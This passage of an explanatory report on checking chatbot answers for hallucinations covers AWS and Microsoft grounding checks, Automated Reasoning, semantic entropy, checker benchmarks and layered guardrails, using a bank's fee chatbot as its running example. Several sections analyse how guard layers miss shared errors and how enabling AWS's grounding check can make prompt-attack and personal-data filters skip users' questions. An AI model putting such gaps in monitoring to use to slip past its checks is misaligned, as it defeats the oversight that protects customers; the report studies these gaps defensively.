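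A bank's chatbot needs the Standard tier, for which AWS suggests starting with both thresholds at 0.7. The developer has to specify the tier in every update to the guardrail, because an update that omits it returns the check to Classic. The same answer can get different scores in the two tiers, so a threshold that worked well before such an update may work badly afterwards.

Both tiers accept up to 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 characters of question and 5,000 characters of answer. The fee list is far below the source limit, but a customer who pastes in a long complaint could exceed the question limit. AWS's guide doesn't explain how the check combines individual statements into a grounding score, so the bank would benefit from testing the check on long, mostly correct answers that each contain one wrong price.

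### Microsoft's groundedness detection

Microsoft's service can take the customer's question as well as the answer and its sources. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes settings that adjust the check to the domain (medical or generic) and the task (summarising or answering questions). According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the sources can contain up to 55,000 characters, and the limit for the answer and the question is 7,500. A question needs at least three words.

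The service has two modes. The faster one, for live applications, reports whether the answer contains unsupported text, which passages are unsupported and what share of the answer they make up. The slower reasoning mode, which Microsoft recommends for development and debugging, also gives a reason for each flagged passage.

The share of unsupported text can be misleading, for the same reason as an average. The false sentence "A checking account with us has no fees." has 39 characters, which is 5% of a 780-character answer, if Microsoft measures the share by length. If the bank acted only when more than 10% of an answer was unsupported, it would let this sentence through. The bank should act on the yes-or-no result or the list of flagged passages instead.

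A check can also fail without any warning. *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (J C, 2025), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, describes a test with texts of different lengths. The service flagged an unsupported text of 750 characters, but at 751 characters it reported that it had found nothing unsupported. It returned an error message only above 7,500 characters. A Microsoft moderator confirmed the bug in April 2025 but gave no date for a fix. An application that relied on the service would have treated its longer answers as checked and sound. A developer can detect such failures by regularly sending the service a long answer with a known error.

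Microsoft's optional correction feature, which is in preview, rewrites unsupported text before the customer receives it. The Microsoft blog post *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024) describes the steps. When the detector flags a sentence, the service prompts a language model to compare it with the source. If the sentence has nothing in common with the source, the model may delete it. Otherwise, the model rewrites it to match the source.

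The chatbot's reply might become "Opening a checking account is free, and keeping one costs $10 a month", which would help the customer much more than a message that the answer is unavailable. But the language model that rewrites the reply can also make mistakes, so a careful developer would run the check again on the new text.

Correcting an answer can also remove information. In an example from Microsoft, the answer gives an interest rate of 5%, while the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The figure now matches the source, but the date is missing, so a customer who reads the answer a year later cannot tell how old the figure is.

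The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* points out that the feature makes text more consistent with its sources but doesn't improve accuracy overall. If the fee list is outdated, the feature could make a true answer false. For example, if the chatbot gives the new fee of $12 because the customer mentioned it, the feature will "correct" it to the outdated $10.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

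In a grounding check, a model judges whether one text supports another. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks leave the final decision to formal logic.

The work starts before the chatbot goes live. The developer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters that contains the company's rules, and the software turns it into a policy, a set of variables and logical rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example from a staff handbook, under which full-time employees can take parental leave after more than 12 months. In logical notation, the rule is:

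(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

The software also produces a report that links each rule to the statements in the document it is based on, so someone who knows the handbook but not formal logic can review the policy.

Once the chatbot is running, each check has two stages. First, several language models independently translate the question and the answer into values for the variables. If a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they are eligible for parental leave and the chatbot says yes, the translation is `isFullTime = true`, `tenureMonths = 18` and `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`.

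In the second stage, a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, tests the answer against the rules. There are three main results:

- **Valid:** given the rules and the facts in the question, the answer has to be true.
- **Invalid:** given the rules and the facts, the answer can't be true.
- **Satisfiable:** the answer could be true or false, depending on something that nobody has mentioned.

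For the bank, the policy could contain the rule that a checking account has a monthly fee of 10. "A checking account with us has no fees" should translate to a monthly fee of 0. The fee can't be both 0 and 10, so the result is "invalid". The software also returns the broken rule, which the application can give to the chatbot with a request to try again.

But suppose the bank waives the fee for students, and the customer hasn't said whether they are one. The result is "satisfiable", and the software returns one scenario in which the reply is true and one in which it is false. The application could use these scenarios, which an ordinary grounding check doesn't provide, to ask whether the customer is a student.

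AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the checks report their findings but don't block anything, and that they can't check an answer that the application displays as the model writes it. If the bank's developer hasn't written code to act on an "invalid" result, the customer still gets the reply that the check proved false.

### Where translation into logic goes wrong

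In a post on the economics of verification, AWS says that the system "never asserts something it cannot prove". That fairly describes the solver, but the proof starts from a translation, which AWS acknowledges may contain errors because language models produce it.

This could happen with the chatbot's reply. Suppose the policy has one variable for the opening fee and another for the monthly fee. The words "no fees" should set both to 0. If the models set only the opening fee to 0, the solver will correctly prove that opening an account is free and return "valid". The models would have made the same mistake as the chatbot, and the result would look like a mathematical proof that the reply was right.

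The models can also get units wrong. If the description of the variable tenureMonths says only "How long the employee has worked", they may translate "2 years" as 2 instead of 24. AWS recommends a description that specifies complete months and explains how to convert years. It calls variable descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation.

The policy may also lack a variable for something that matters. In AWS's example, a student writes that they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the software may return "valid". It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it couldn't translate, but the developer has to read that list.

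To catch doubtful translations, AWS measures what share of the models agree. If that share is below the minimum the developer set, the software reports the input as ambiguous. A higher minimum means fewer wrong results but leaves more answers without a clear result. When an answer produces several findings, the overall result is the most serious one, and AWS ranks "ambiguous" as more serious than "invalid". A developer who reads only the overall result could therefore miss a proven error.

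AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a tool that rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations less common, and another that suggests changes to a policy that fails the developer's tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* says that the developer approves each change. It also says that the company's advertised accuracy of up to 99% applies only to unambiguous translations, which leaves out the hardest cases.

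Hou, Erata and colleagues at North Carolina State University and AWS (2026) tested how well small models do the translation in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*. They used FOLIO, a benchmark of logical statements in ordinary English. A model with 7 billion parameters translated 16% of the statements correctly at the first attempt, and 44% after the researchers trained it for the task. Even with ten attempts at each statement, the trained model produced a correct translation for only 55%. A bank's fee rules are much simpler than these statements, and AWS's product may use far stronger models, so the bank should expect better results.

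### Searching the web for evidence

The methods described so far need the developer to supply a document or a set of rules. A general-purpose chatbot often has neither, so a check has to find its own evidence. It can turn each claim into a search query, retrieve web pages and test whether they support the claim, as in an ordinary grounding check. IBM's OneShield works similarly but searches a fixed collection of texts.

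A web search works well for checking claims about well-known public facts because it usually finds a correct answer, as in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. The claim about the checking account is harder to check. The software first has to replace "us" with the bank's name, or it will find the fees of other banks. It may still find an old version of the bank's price page, or a comparison site with the same mistake as the chatbot's answer. A search can't check a claim about the customer's own balance, because no public page shows it.

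### Citations produced with the answer

Some systems attach citations to their answers. A model can write the citations itself, as the Polish PLLuM models do when they answer from retrieved documents, but it generates them like any other text and can get them wrong. Software can instead match each claim to the retrieved passages. One Google Cloud programming interface lists passages for each claim, with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each passage.

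A citation shows readers where to check a claim, but they still have to check it themselves, and many never click on a source. The source may also fail to support the claim, as Wolf River alleges in its suit against Google.

One of the examples in *Check grounding with RAG* seems to have a misplaced citation. The claim that *Titanic* came out in 1997 is cited to a passage whose only date is 1912, when the ship sank. The other passage gives 1997, so the claim is correct and supported, but a reader who followed the citation wouldn't find the year. This may just be a slip in the documentation.

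A missing citation can be more useful than a present one, because an application could hide the uncited sentence or mark it as unconfirmed. Google Cloud gave the sentence about Brad Pitt no citation because no passage supported all of it. The developer can also raise the citation threshold, 0.6 by default, to get fewer but stronger citations.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The last method needs no evidence from outside the model. The software sends the model the same question several times and compares the answers. If the model is guessing, its answers will often differ, as the three titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation did.

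To measure disagreement, the software can group answers that have the same meaning and calculate the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the formula adds up the terms for all the groups. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 if nine agree and one differs, and 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups. More exact versions of the formula use the model's own probabilities.

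Hou and colleagues used this measure to choose among ten translations of the same sentence. When the entropy was low, they accepted the largest group. When it was moderate, they used a language model to choose between the two largest groups, because the correct translation was sometimes in the second. When it was high, they tried to merge the top two translations or discarded the sentence.

When answers share a cause of error, their agreement is not evidence that they are true. Suppose the chatbot misreads the fee list and wrongly answers "no fees" 90% of the time. If the software takes the majority of five answers, it will be wrong more than 99% of the time. Extra samples give a better estimate of the answer the model tends to produce, which in this case is wrong.

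Five answers from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so comparing them is a weaker check than comparing answers from independent sources. Using several different models, as AWS does for its translations, helps somewhat. But the models have probably learned from much of the same text, and they would all be reading the same easily misread list.

Disagreement is a useful warning that a model may be guessing, but low entropy can mean either that the model reliably gives the correct answer or that it makes the same mistake every time.

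### Delay and cost

Google designed its check to take less than half a second, so that a chatbot can use it on every answer. Microsoft warns that reasoning and correction add time and cost, and its 2024 instructions require the developer to supply a GPT-4o model for both. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* states that, for text in general, the company's safety service charges by units of up to 1,000 characters, so a 7,500-character text counts as eight units.

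AWS charges for each Automated Reasoning request, even if the result is "ambiguous". Requests take longer when the policy has more variables. Hou and colleagues report that translation into logic took a median of 16.7 seconds with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a large model from 2025, and 4.0 seconds with the small model they had trained. A customer asking about fees might wait four seconds for a reply, but probably not 17.

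A web search adds at least one query and one comparison for every claim. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed to generate the answer. The samples can run at the same time, but the software then has to wait for the slowest. With the larger model in that study, one translation in ten took more than 28 seconds. If ten translations ran in parallel and their times were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one took longer than that.

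AWS suggests saving money on Automated Reasoning checks by storing results and reusing them for identical or similar queries. This would suit a bank, where thousands of customers ask what a checking account costs. But "What does it cost to open a checking account?" and "What does it cost to have a checking account?" differ by only one word and can have different answers. If the software treated them as the same question, it could reuse a "valid" result for the answer "no fees" and send that answer, unchecked, to a customer for whose question it is false.

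## How accurate source checks are and what they miss

The best published source checkers catch about three in four unsupported statements, but they also reject nearly one in five statements that the source supports. These rates come from difficult texts, and a checker that only has to read a one-page fee list should do better. Even a perfect checker will pass a false answer if the fee list contains the same error.

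### What the best checkers score

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, in which a checker gets a document and one claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. The test set has 29,320 claims from 11 existing datasets, including summaries of news and meetings, Wikipedia sentences with their citations, and long answers to questions. Expert annotators labelled all the claims, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

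Checkers are ranked by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the highest average as of mid-November, 79.5%. Their system has two or three models from different companies check each claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but froze it before the test, ran the test once and published every prediction. The best single model, Nimble, scores almost the same. The five models ranked below Hobbs and Hinson's system are all within a point of each other, so their order means little.

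One of the five is Jev, which Cognetti and Krishnamachari used as a harm filter. It scores 78.7% as a source checker, a task in which it is given a document and asked a different question.

Progress has been slow. An earlier leader, a small model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, scored 77.4%, according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*. It was compared with 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Checkers with similar average accuracy can make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted 82% of supported claims and rejected 77% of unsupported ones. One of the cheap models inside it, working alone, accepted 89% and rejected 67%. The system's third model, a general-purpose frontier model, was the strictest. On a tenth of the claims, it accepted 80% of those that were supported and rejected 80% of those that weren't.

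### What these rates would mean for the bank

Suppose again that the bank's chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, each making one claim, and that 10,000 of them contain a wrong price. If the check had the same error rates as Hobbs and Hinson's system, it would catch 7,720 wrong prices and miss 2,280. It would also reject about 179,000 correct answers, so only 4% of the answers it rejected would be wrong.

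Checking answers against the bank's short fee list should produce far fewer false alarms. But even a check that rejected 1% of correct answers would raise 9,900 false alarms, more than the number of wrong prices it caught.

RAGTruth is a widely used collection of real answers from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Human annotators marked every passage that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. According to *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), the collection has 15,090 answers for training and 2,700 for testing, divided evenly between question answering, summaries and texts written from data. The labels also separate obvious errors from subtle ones (*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, 2026).

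Hobbs and Hinson's system has a balanced accuracy of 88% on the 16,371 RAGTruth claims in LLM-AggreFact, but about two-thirds of its rejections were false alarms. Only 1,269 of the claims are unsupported. The system caught about 1,150 of those and wrongly rejected about 2,280 supported claims.

Researchers who test checkers on whole RAGTruth answers usually report F1, which falls when a checker raises many false alarms. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports a best F1 of 71.7 out of 100.

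Some of these false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the original labels miss many errors, so its tests use a subset of 408 examples with more complete labels.

### Long sources and real mistakes

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark called TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 items, with sources of up to 94,000 characters and answers from three models. Between two and six of the 18 trained annotators labelled each sentence. About 35% of the answers contain something that the source contradicts or doesn't mention.

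The best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, scored an F1 of 69.4. It caught 82% of the faulty answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were faulty. A current model would presumably do better. On sources longer than 5,000 characters, or about two pages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 fell to 62, and the other methods' scores fell to between 50 and 59.

The work was hard for people too. During training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

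A single wrong detail in a long text is especially hard to catch. LLM-AggreFact includes a set of news summaries with 57 unsupported claims. Each summary is several sentences long, and its source is a full article. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of these claims, while one of its cheap models caught 21 on its own. The system gained much of this advantage by checking each summary one sentence at a time.

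Chen and colleagues also found that deliberate errors are much easier to detect than real ones. A small model trained for the task had an F1 of 99.6 on a benchmark where a language model had written wrong answers on request, but only about 67 on real mistakes. A bank that tested its check by changing "$10" to "$15" in some sample answers would probably overestimate how well the check detects real errors.

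An advertised accuracy figure also means little unless people labelled the test answers. One detector scored 92.9 against labels produced by a language model but 69.2 against human labels.

### How often models stray from a document

FACTS Grounding tests the models that write answers, not the checkers. It has 1,719 examples with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*. People wrote the requests, and two language models judge the answers. An answer counts as accurate only if it addresses the request and every claim that needs support has it.

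Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. Today's models are several versions newer.

These scores depend on how accurate the judges are. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 answers. Both judges had an F1 of about 65 when averaged over grounded and ungrounded answers, but 46 and 50 on the ungrounded answers alone. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% on an earlier version of the benchmark, which used the same requests with different judges. The change of judges probably explains most of the drop to 74.2%.

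Vectara, which sells retrieval tools, runs a similar leaderboard for summaries. Its own checker scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Hobbs and Hinson looked up the latest models from the four big American companies (Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic) there in late October 2026. The lowest hallucination rate among them was 6.5% and the highest 19.2%. Those rates include the checker's false alarms. If it wrongly rejected 5% of good summaries, false alarms would account for most of the 6.5% rate.

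Models did even worse on shopping and gaming questions. In *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), the best model passed 70.8% of the grounding tests and the worst 38.0%.

| Benchmark | What the labels show | Who labelled the items | Size | A strong recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Whether a document supports a claim | Expert annotators | 29,320 test claims | 79.5% balanced accuracy (November 2026) |
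| RAGTruth | Which passages of an answer lack support | Human annotators | 2,700 test answers | F1 of 71.7 (May 2026) |
| TRIVIA+ | Whether a source supports each sentence | 18 trained annotators | 3,224 items | F1 of 69.4 (May 2026) |
| FACTS Grounding | Whether a source supports a whole answer | Two language models | 1,719 requests | 74.2% of answers accurate (December 2025) |

### Amazon's and Microsoft's products

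The AWS and Microsoft guides to their source checks contain no accuracy figures, and independent tests of either product are hard to find. Chen and colleagues all work for Amazon, but they didn't include Amazon's check in their comparison.

A bank therefore has to measure the accuracy itself. It could collect 200 real chatbot answers that employees have found to be wrong, along with a larger set of correct ones, and run the check on both. If the check caught 170 of the 200, its true catch rate would probably be between 80% and 90%.

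### Two figures from complete systems

*Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (Bokkasam and D, 2026) describes a question-answering system for companies, such as banks, that can't send their data elsewhere. Depending on the settings, the system deletes an unsupported claim, labels it "not verified" or sends it to a person. In the researchers' tests, the source check flagged roughly 12% to 15% of the claims in unfiltered answers from Granite 8B, a small IBM model, as unsupported.

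That range is the share of all claims the check flagged, not the share of false claims it caught. The paper gives no sample size or miss rate alongside it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported and the check was as accurate as the cheap model in Hobbs and Hinson's test. It would flag 33 of those 50 and 104 of the other 950, or 13.7% of all claims. The IBM figure could therefore come from a model that is wrong 5% of the time and a check whose flags are mostly false alarms, or from a worse model and an excellent check.

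SafeShield, a set of safety checks for small models, compares repeated answers to the same question and treats disagreement as a warning. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) tested this on 400 answers, 64 of which were wrong. Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, the check rates the wrong one as more suspicious 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Its F1 score was 42.7, about what a check would get if it caught 42 of the 64 wrong answers and also flagged 91 right ones. This was still the best of the methods Zhou and colleagues compared, including asking a language model a single question. But the questions were chosen to be confusing, and the model had only 4 billion parameters.

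### False answers that a source check accepts

The table gives six ways in which an answer can pass a source check and still mislead a customer. The fees are invented.

| What goes wrong | The bank's documents | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The source is out of date | The list gives a 1% charge for international transfers, which the bank has since raised to 1.5% | "International transfers cost 1%." |
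| The search missed the right document | A separate page gives a $4 fee for students, but the software retrieved only the general list | To a student: "Your account costs $10 a month." |
| Two sources conflict | Last year's list says $8 a month and this year's says $10 | "The account costs $8 a month." |
| The answer omits a condition | There is no monthly fee if the balance stays above $1,500 | "You can have this account with no monthly fee." |
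| An inference goes too far | There is no charge for domestic transfers | "You can send any amount within the country for free." |
| No source exists | Nothing about next year's prices | "The fee will stay the same next year." |

Microsoft's check can't keep sources accurate and up to date, and the company tells customers to do this themselves, especially in fields such as finance and healthcare.

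Retrieval failures are probably more common in practice than in tests. Zhou and colleagues gave their software ten passages per question, nine of them unrelated, and it always ranked the right one among the top three. A real bank has dozens of pages about accounts, many of them similar.

When sources conflict, the result depends on how the check combines them. AWS's guide doesn't cover this case, so an answer that matches either the old or the current fee list might pass. The bank can avoid the problem by removing old lists from the collection.

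Omissions are harder to fix, because a check that only tests for support can't detect them when every word of the answer is supported. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023) gives the example of an answer about a drug's side effects that reports only some of the opinions in the sources.

One remedy is to write down in advance what a good answer must include. For the FACTS tests on questions about images, people list the essential facts for each question, and a model checks separately whether the answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything. 64.7% of GPT-5's answers contained no contradiction, but only 44.1% also covered the essential facts, so about one in five had no contradictions but was incomplete. A bank could require every answer about the cost of an account to state the monthly fee and any condition for avoiding it.

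A source check may not run if there is no source. SafeShield retrieves passages only when it finds a good enough match. Otherwise the model answers from its own knowledge, and the system skips the source check. Customers' most unusual questions therefore get the least checking, even though the model is most likely to guess when answering them.

Running the check without passages does not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 200 answers that did have sources. Withholding the passages from the final check reduced correct decisions from 96.0% to 69.5%, mostly because the check blocked far more answers.

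### Correct answers that a source check rejects

A stricter check catches more inferences that go too far, but it also rejects sound ones. Suppose a customer asks what an account costs per year, and the chatbot answers "$120" from a fee list that gives only the monthly fee of $10. AWS's Classic tier, which penalises even reasonable inferences, might reject this answer. The less strict Standard tier should be more likely to accept it, but could also accept an inference that goes too far, such as the claim that a customer can send any amount for free.

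Hobbs and Hinson's results show how much strictness can cost. On claims from Wikipedia, their system accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while one of its cheap models accepted 88%. In a small sample of the errors, the system had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or refused to confirm a claim because of a trivial missing detail. (AI agents, not people, reviewed that sample.)

Their system also has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. When this rule decided the result, it rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones. A supported claim can fail the check because it says "12" where the source says "a dozen", or because it adds up two figures from the source.

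False alarms can also make a check less useful over time. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

### Languages

Microsoft's groundedness detection supports only English. The service doesn't reject text in other languages, so a developer who sends it Polish answers could get results that look normal but may be unreliable. AWS's Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish. Its Standard tier supports the same languages as AWS's Standard content filters, which gives customers who work in other languages another reason to choose it.

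A company that works in several languages should measure the check's accuracy in each one. It could also translate the answer and the source into English before running the check, but a translation error might create a contradiction or hide one.

### How often frontier models are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the questions and on whether the model can search the web. The FACTS tests include 2,104 questions that models answer from memory and 1,884 that they answer with a search tool (Google DeepMind, *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025). The table gives results from December 2025.

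| Model | Right from memory | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% | 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% | 10% |

In the remaining cases with search, the model didn't commit to an answer. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the benefit of searching. Both sets are deliberately hard, and the search set leaves out every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

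Newer figures come from AA-Omniscience, which tests what models know without searching. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but the rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly. It answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

The same measure varies widely between models. In June 2026, it was 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 86% for GPT-5.5, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026).

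Ordinary conversations produce fewer errors than these tests. On prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use, about 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, according to OpenAI figures reported by the news site Aigazine. Aigazine doesn't say whether the model could search, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model.

### A separate checker or a stronger model

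Some developers argue for a separate check on every answer. Hobbs and Hinson point out that newer models don't always stray less from their sources. On Vectara's leaderboard, GPT-4.1, from April 2025, strays at a rate of 5.6%, lower than the newest models from all four big companies. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 12.1%, while the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 7.0%. A separate checker can also record the evidence for each decision, which helps a company explain a mistake later.

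Cossio describes a proof that any computable language model will give a wrong output for some inputs, and concludes that models can't remove their own errors without outside help. But the proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and it also applies to a checker that is itself a language model. In the proof, each input has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as an error. The proof therefore doesn't conflict with OpenAI's view that a model can avoid hallucinations by declining to answer.

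The opposing view is that better models with search will solve most of the problem. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on FACTS was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on search questions and 35% lower on questions answered from memory. ChatGPT also stopped repeating its false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen once it began searching the web. As models improve, a larger share of a checker's flags will be false alarms. If 0.1% of the bank's answers were wrong instead of 1%, about 0.4% of the flags from Hobbs and Hinson's system would be correct, down from 4%.

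The case for search is strong for questions about well-known public facts, but weaker for the bank, because the model already has the document that contains the answer. On FACTS Grounding, which tests how accurately models answer from a document they are given, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, five points lower than its predecessor.

The two remedies also overlap. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the frontier model alone did about as well as the whole system on a sample of claims. A company could therefore use a strong model as its checker, giving it the fee list and the finished answer in a separate call. This costs more than using a small checker. According to LLM-AggreFact, checking its benchmark costs up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model. The bank could limit the expense by sending the strong model only answers that mention a price.

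## What passes through all the layers

Defence in depth means using several layers of checks so that each can catch what the others miss. It can work well even if every layer is mediocre, as long as each has some chance of catching the error in question. A bank might check its model's replies with a toxicity scan, a personal-data filter, a risk score and human review. If the model falsely tells a customer "A checking account with us has no fees", most of these layers have almost no chance of catching the error.

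### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose a chatbot writes a hateful answer. A toxicity classifier misses 20% of such answers, a second guard model also misses 20%, and a person who approves every answer before delivery misses 30%. These figures are illustrative. If the three make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss the answer is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012

About 12 in every 1,000 hateful answers would reach a customer, compared with 200 if the bank relied on one classifier.

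The reply about fees, by contrast, contains nothing that would normally trigger the harm filters or raise the risk score, and the watermark blocks nothing, so each of these checks misses the reply with a probability close to 1. Suppose the bank also reviews a random 1% of its answers, and its reviewers recognise half of the wrong prices they read. The chance that review misses the reply is 1 − 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.995.

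| Layer | Chance of missing the hateful answer | Chance of missing the wrong fee |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic check | 0.2 | About 1 |
| Second automatic check | 0.2 | About 1 |
| Human review | 0.3 (reads every answer) | 0.995 (reads 1% of answers) |
| All three | 0.012 | About 0.995 |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the first column assumes that a person reads every answer. If the bank also reviewed only 1% of answers for hate, about 40 in 1,000 hateful answers would get through, still far fewer than the 995 in 1,000 answers with wrong fees.

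A source check would help with the fee, but more harm filters wouldn't, since each one multiplies the combined miss rate by about 1. The system that Hobbs and Hinson tested missed 23% of unsupported claims, and a source check with that miss rate would reduce the combined rate from 0.995 to about 0.23.

### Layers that miss the same things

Even the 0.012 is probably too low, because layers tend to fail on the same texts. Suppose 80% of hateful answers are blunt and the other 20% are polite, with no slurs. Each classifier misses 5% of the blunt answers and 80% of the polite ones. The person misses 20% of the blunt answers and 70% of the polite ones. Averaged over all hateful answers, the miss rates are still 20%, 20% and 30%, but the chance that all three miss an answer is now:

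0.8 × (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.09

So 90 in 1,000 hateful answers get through instead of 12, and nearly all of them are polite.

Real guards probably share weaknesses of this kind. Ramnauth and colleagues note that coverage can be incomplete for subtle harms, implicit bias and languages other than English. Two guards that learned from similar examples will often have the same gaps. A bank could choose two guards that disagree more often, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, but some of their disagreements will be false alarms. False alarms also add up. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of good answers, together they flag almost 3%.

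Checks on facts can fail together too. If a grounding check and a reviewer both rely on an out-of-date fee list, both will miss the same wrong price.

### When one layer gets in another's way

A personal-data filter can remove the detail that a grounding check needs. Suppose the bank's page about its advisers lists Ann Lee for mortgages and Tom Berg for business accounts, but the chatbot falsely writes "Ann Lee handles business accounts". If the filter masks names first, the grounding check receives "{NAME} handles business accounts". The page lists somebody who handles business accounts, so the check may well accept the answer.

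The developer can avoid this by running the grounding check on the original text and masking the names afterwards. IBM's OneShield runs its detectors in parallel, so none has to wait for another to finish altering the text.

Amazon's platform has a less obvious conflict between its grounding check and its other filters. The developer has to label the customer's question as the query for the grounding check. The other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, then skip the question, as they skip source text by default, unless the developer adds a second label, `guard_content`. A bank that switches on the grounding check could therefore stop its harm and personal-data filters from reading customers' questions, though they would still scan the chatbot's answers.

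Skipping the other filters is sensible for a fee list that the bank wrote itself, and less sensible for a question from a stranger, who might include a threat or a card number. AWS documents the rule clearly, but a developer who sets up the harm filters first and adds the grounding check months later could easily miss it. Sending the same insulting question before and after adding the grounding check would reveal the problem.

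Developers can combine many checks in frameworks such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which supports hallucination detectors and personal-data filters. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that many of these checks are error-prone models and that heavy layering can add delay and annoy users.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case of a wrong answer from a company's chatbot dates from November 2022, before most of today's products existed. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in Ontario that month, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy excluded requests made after travel.

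The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page that gave the correct rule. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the rule there, and that the airline wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. He wrote that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another, and that a company is responsible for the whole site. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

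(The ruling contains a small factual error of its own. The two fares it lists add up to C$1,640.36, but it gives the total as C$1,630.36, so Moffatt apparently got C$10 too little.)

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody outside the airline knows which checks it had. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that month, so the chatbot probably didn't use a modern language model. The case is therefore poor evidence about how often language models make mistakes.

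This example is better evidence about the layers. The chatbot's answer was courteous and contained no personal data, so toxicity and personal-data filters would have let it through whatever software produced it. A grounding check with access to the linked page would have had a good chance of catching the mistake, because the answer directly contradicted the page.

### News questions put to four assistants

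The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger test of current-affairs answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the researchers didn't choose them to be difficult.

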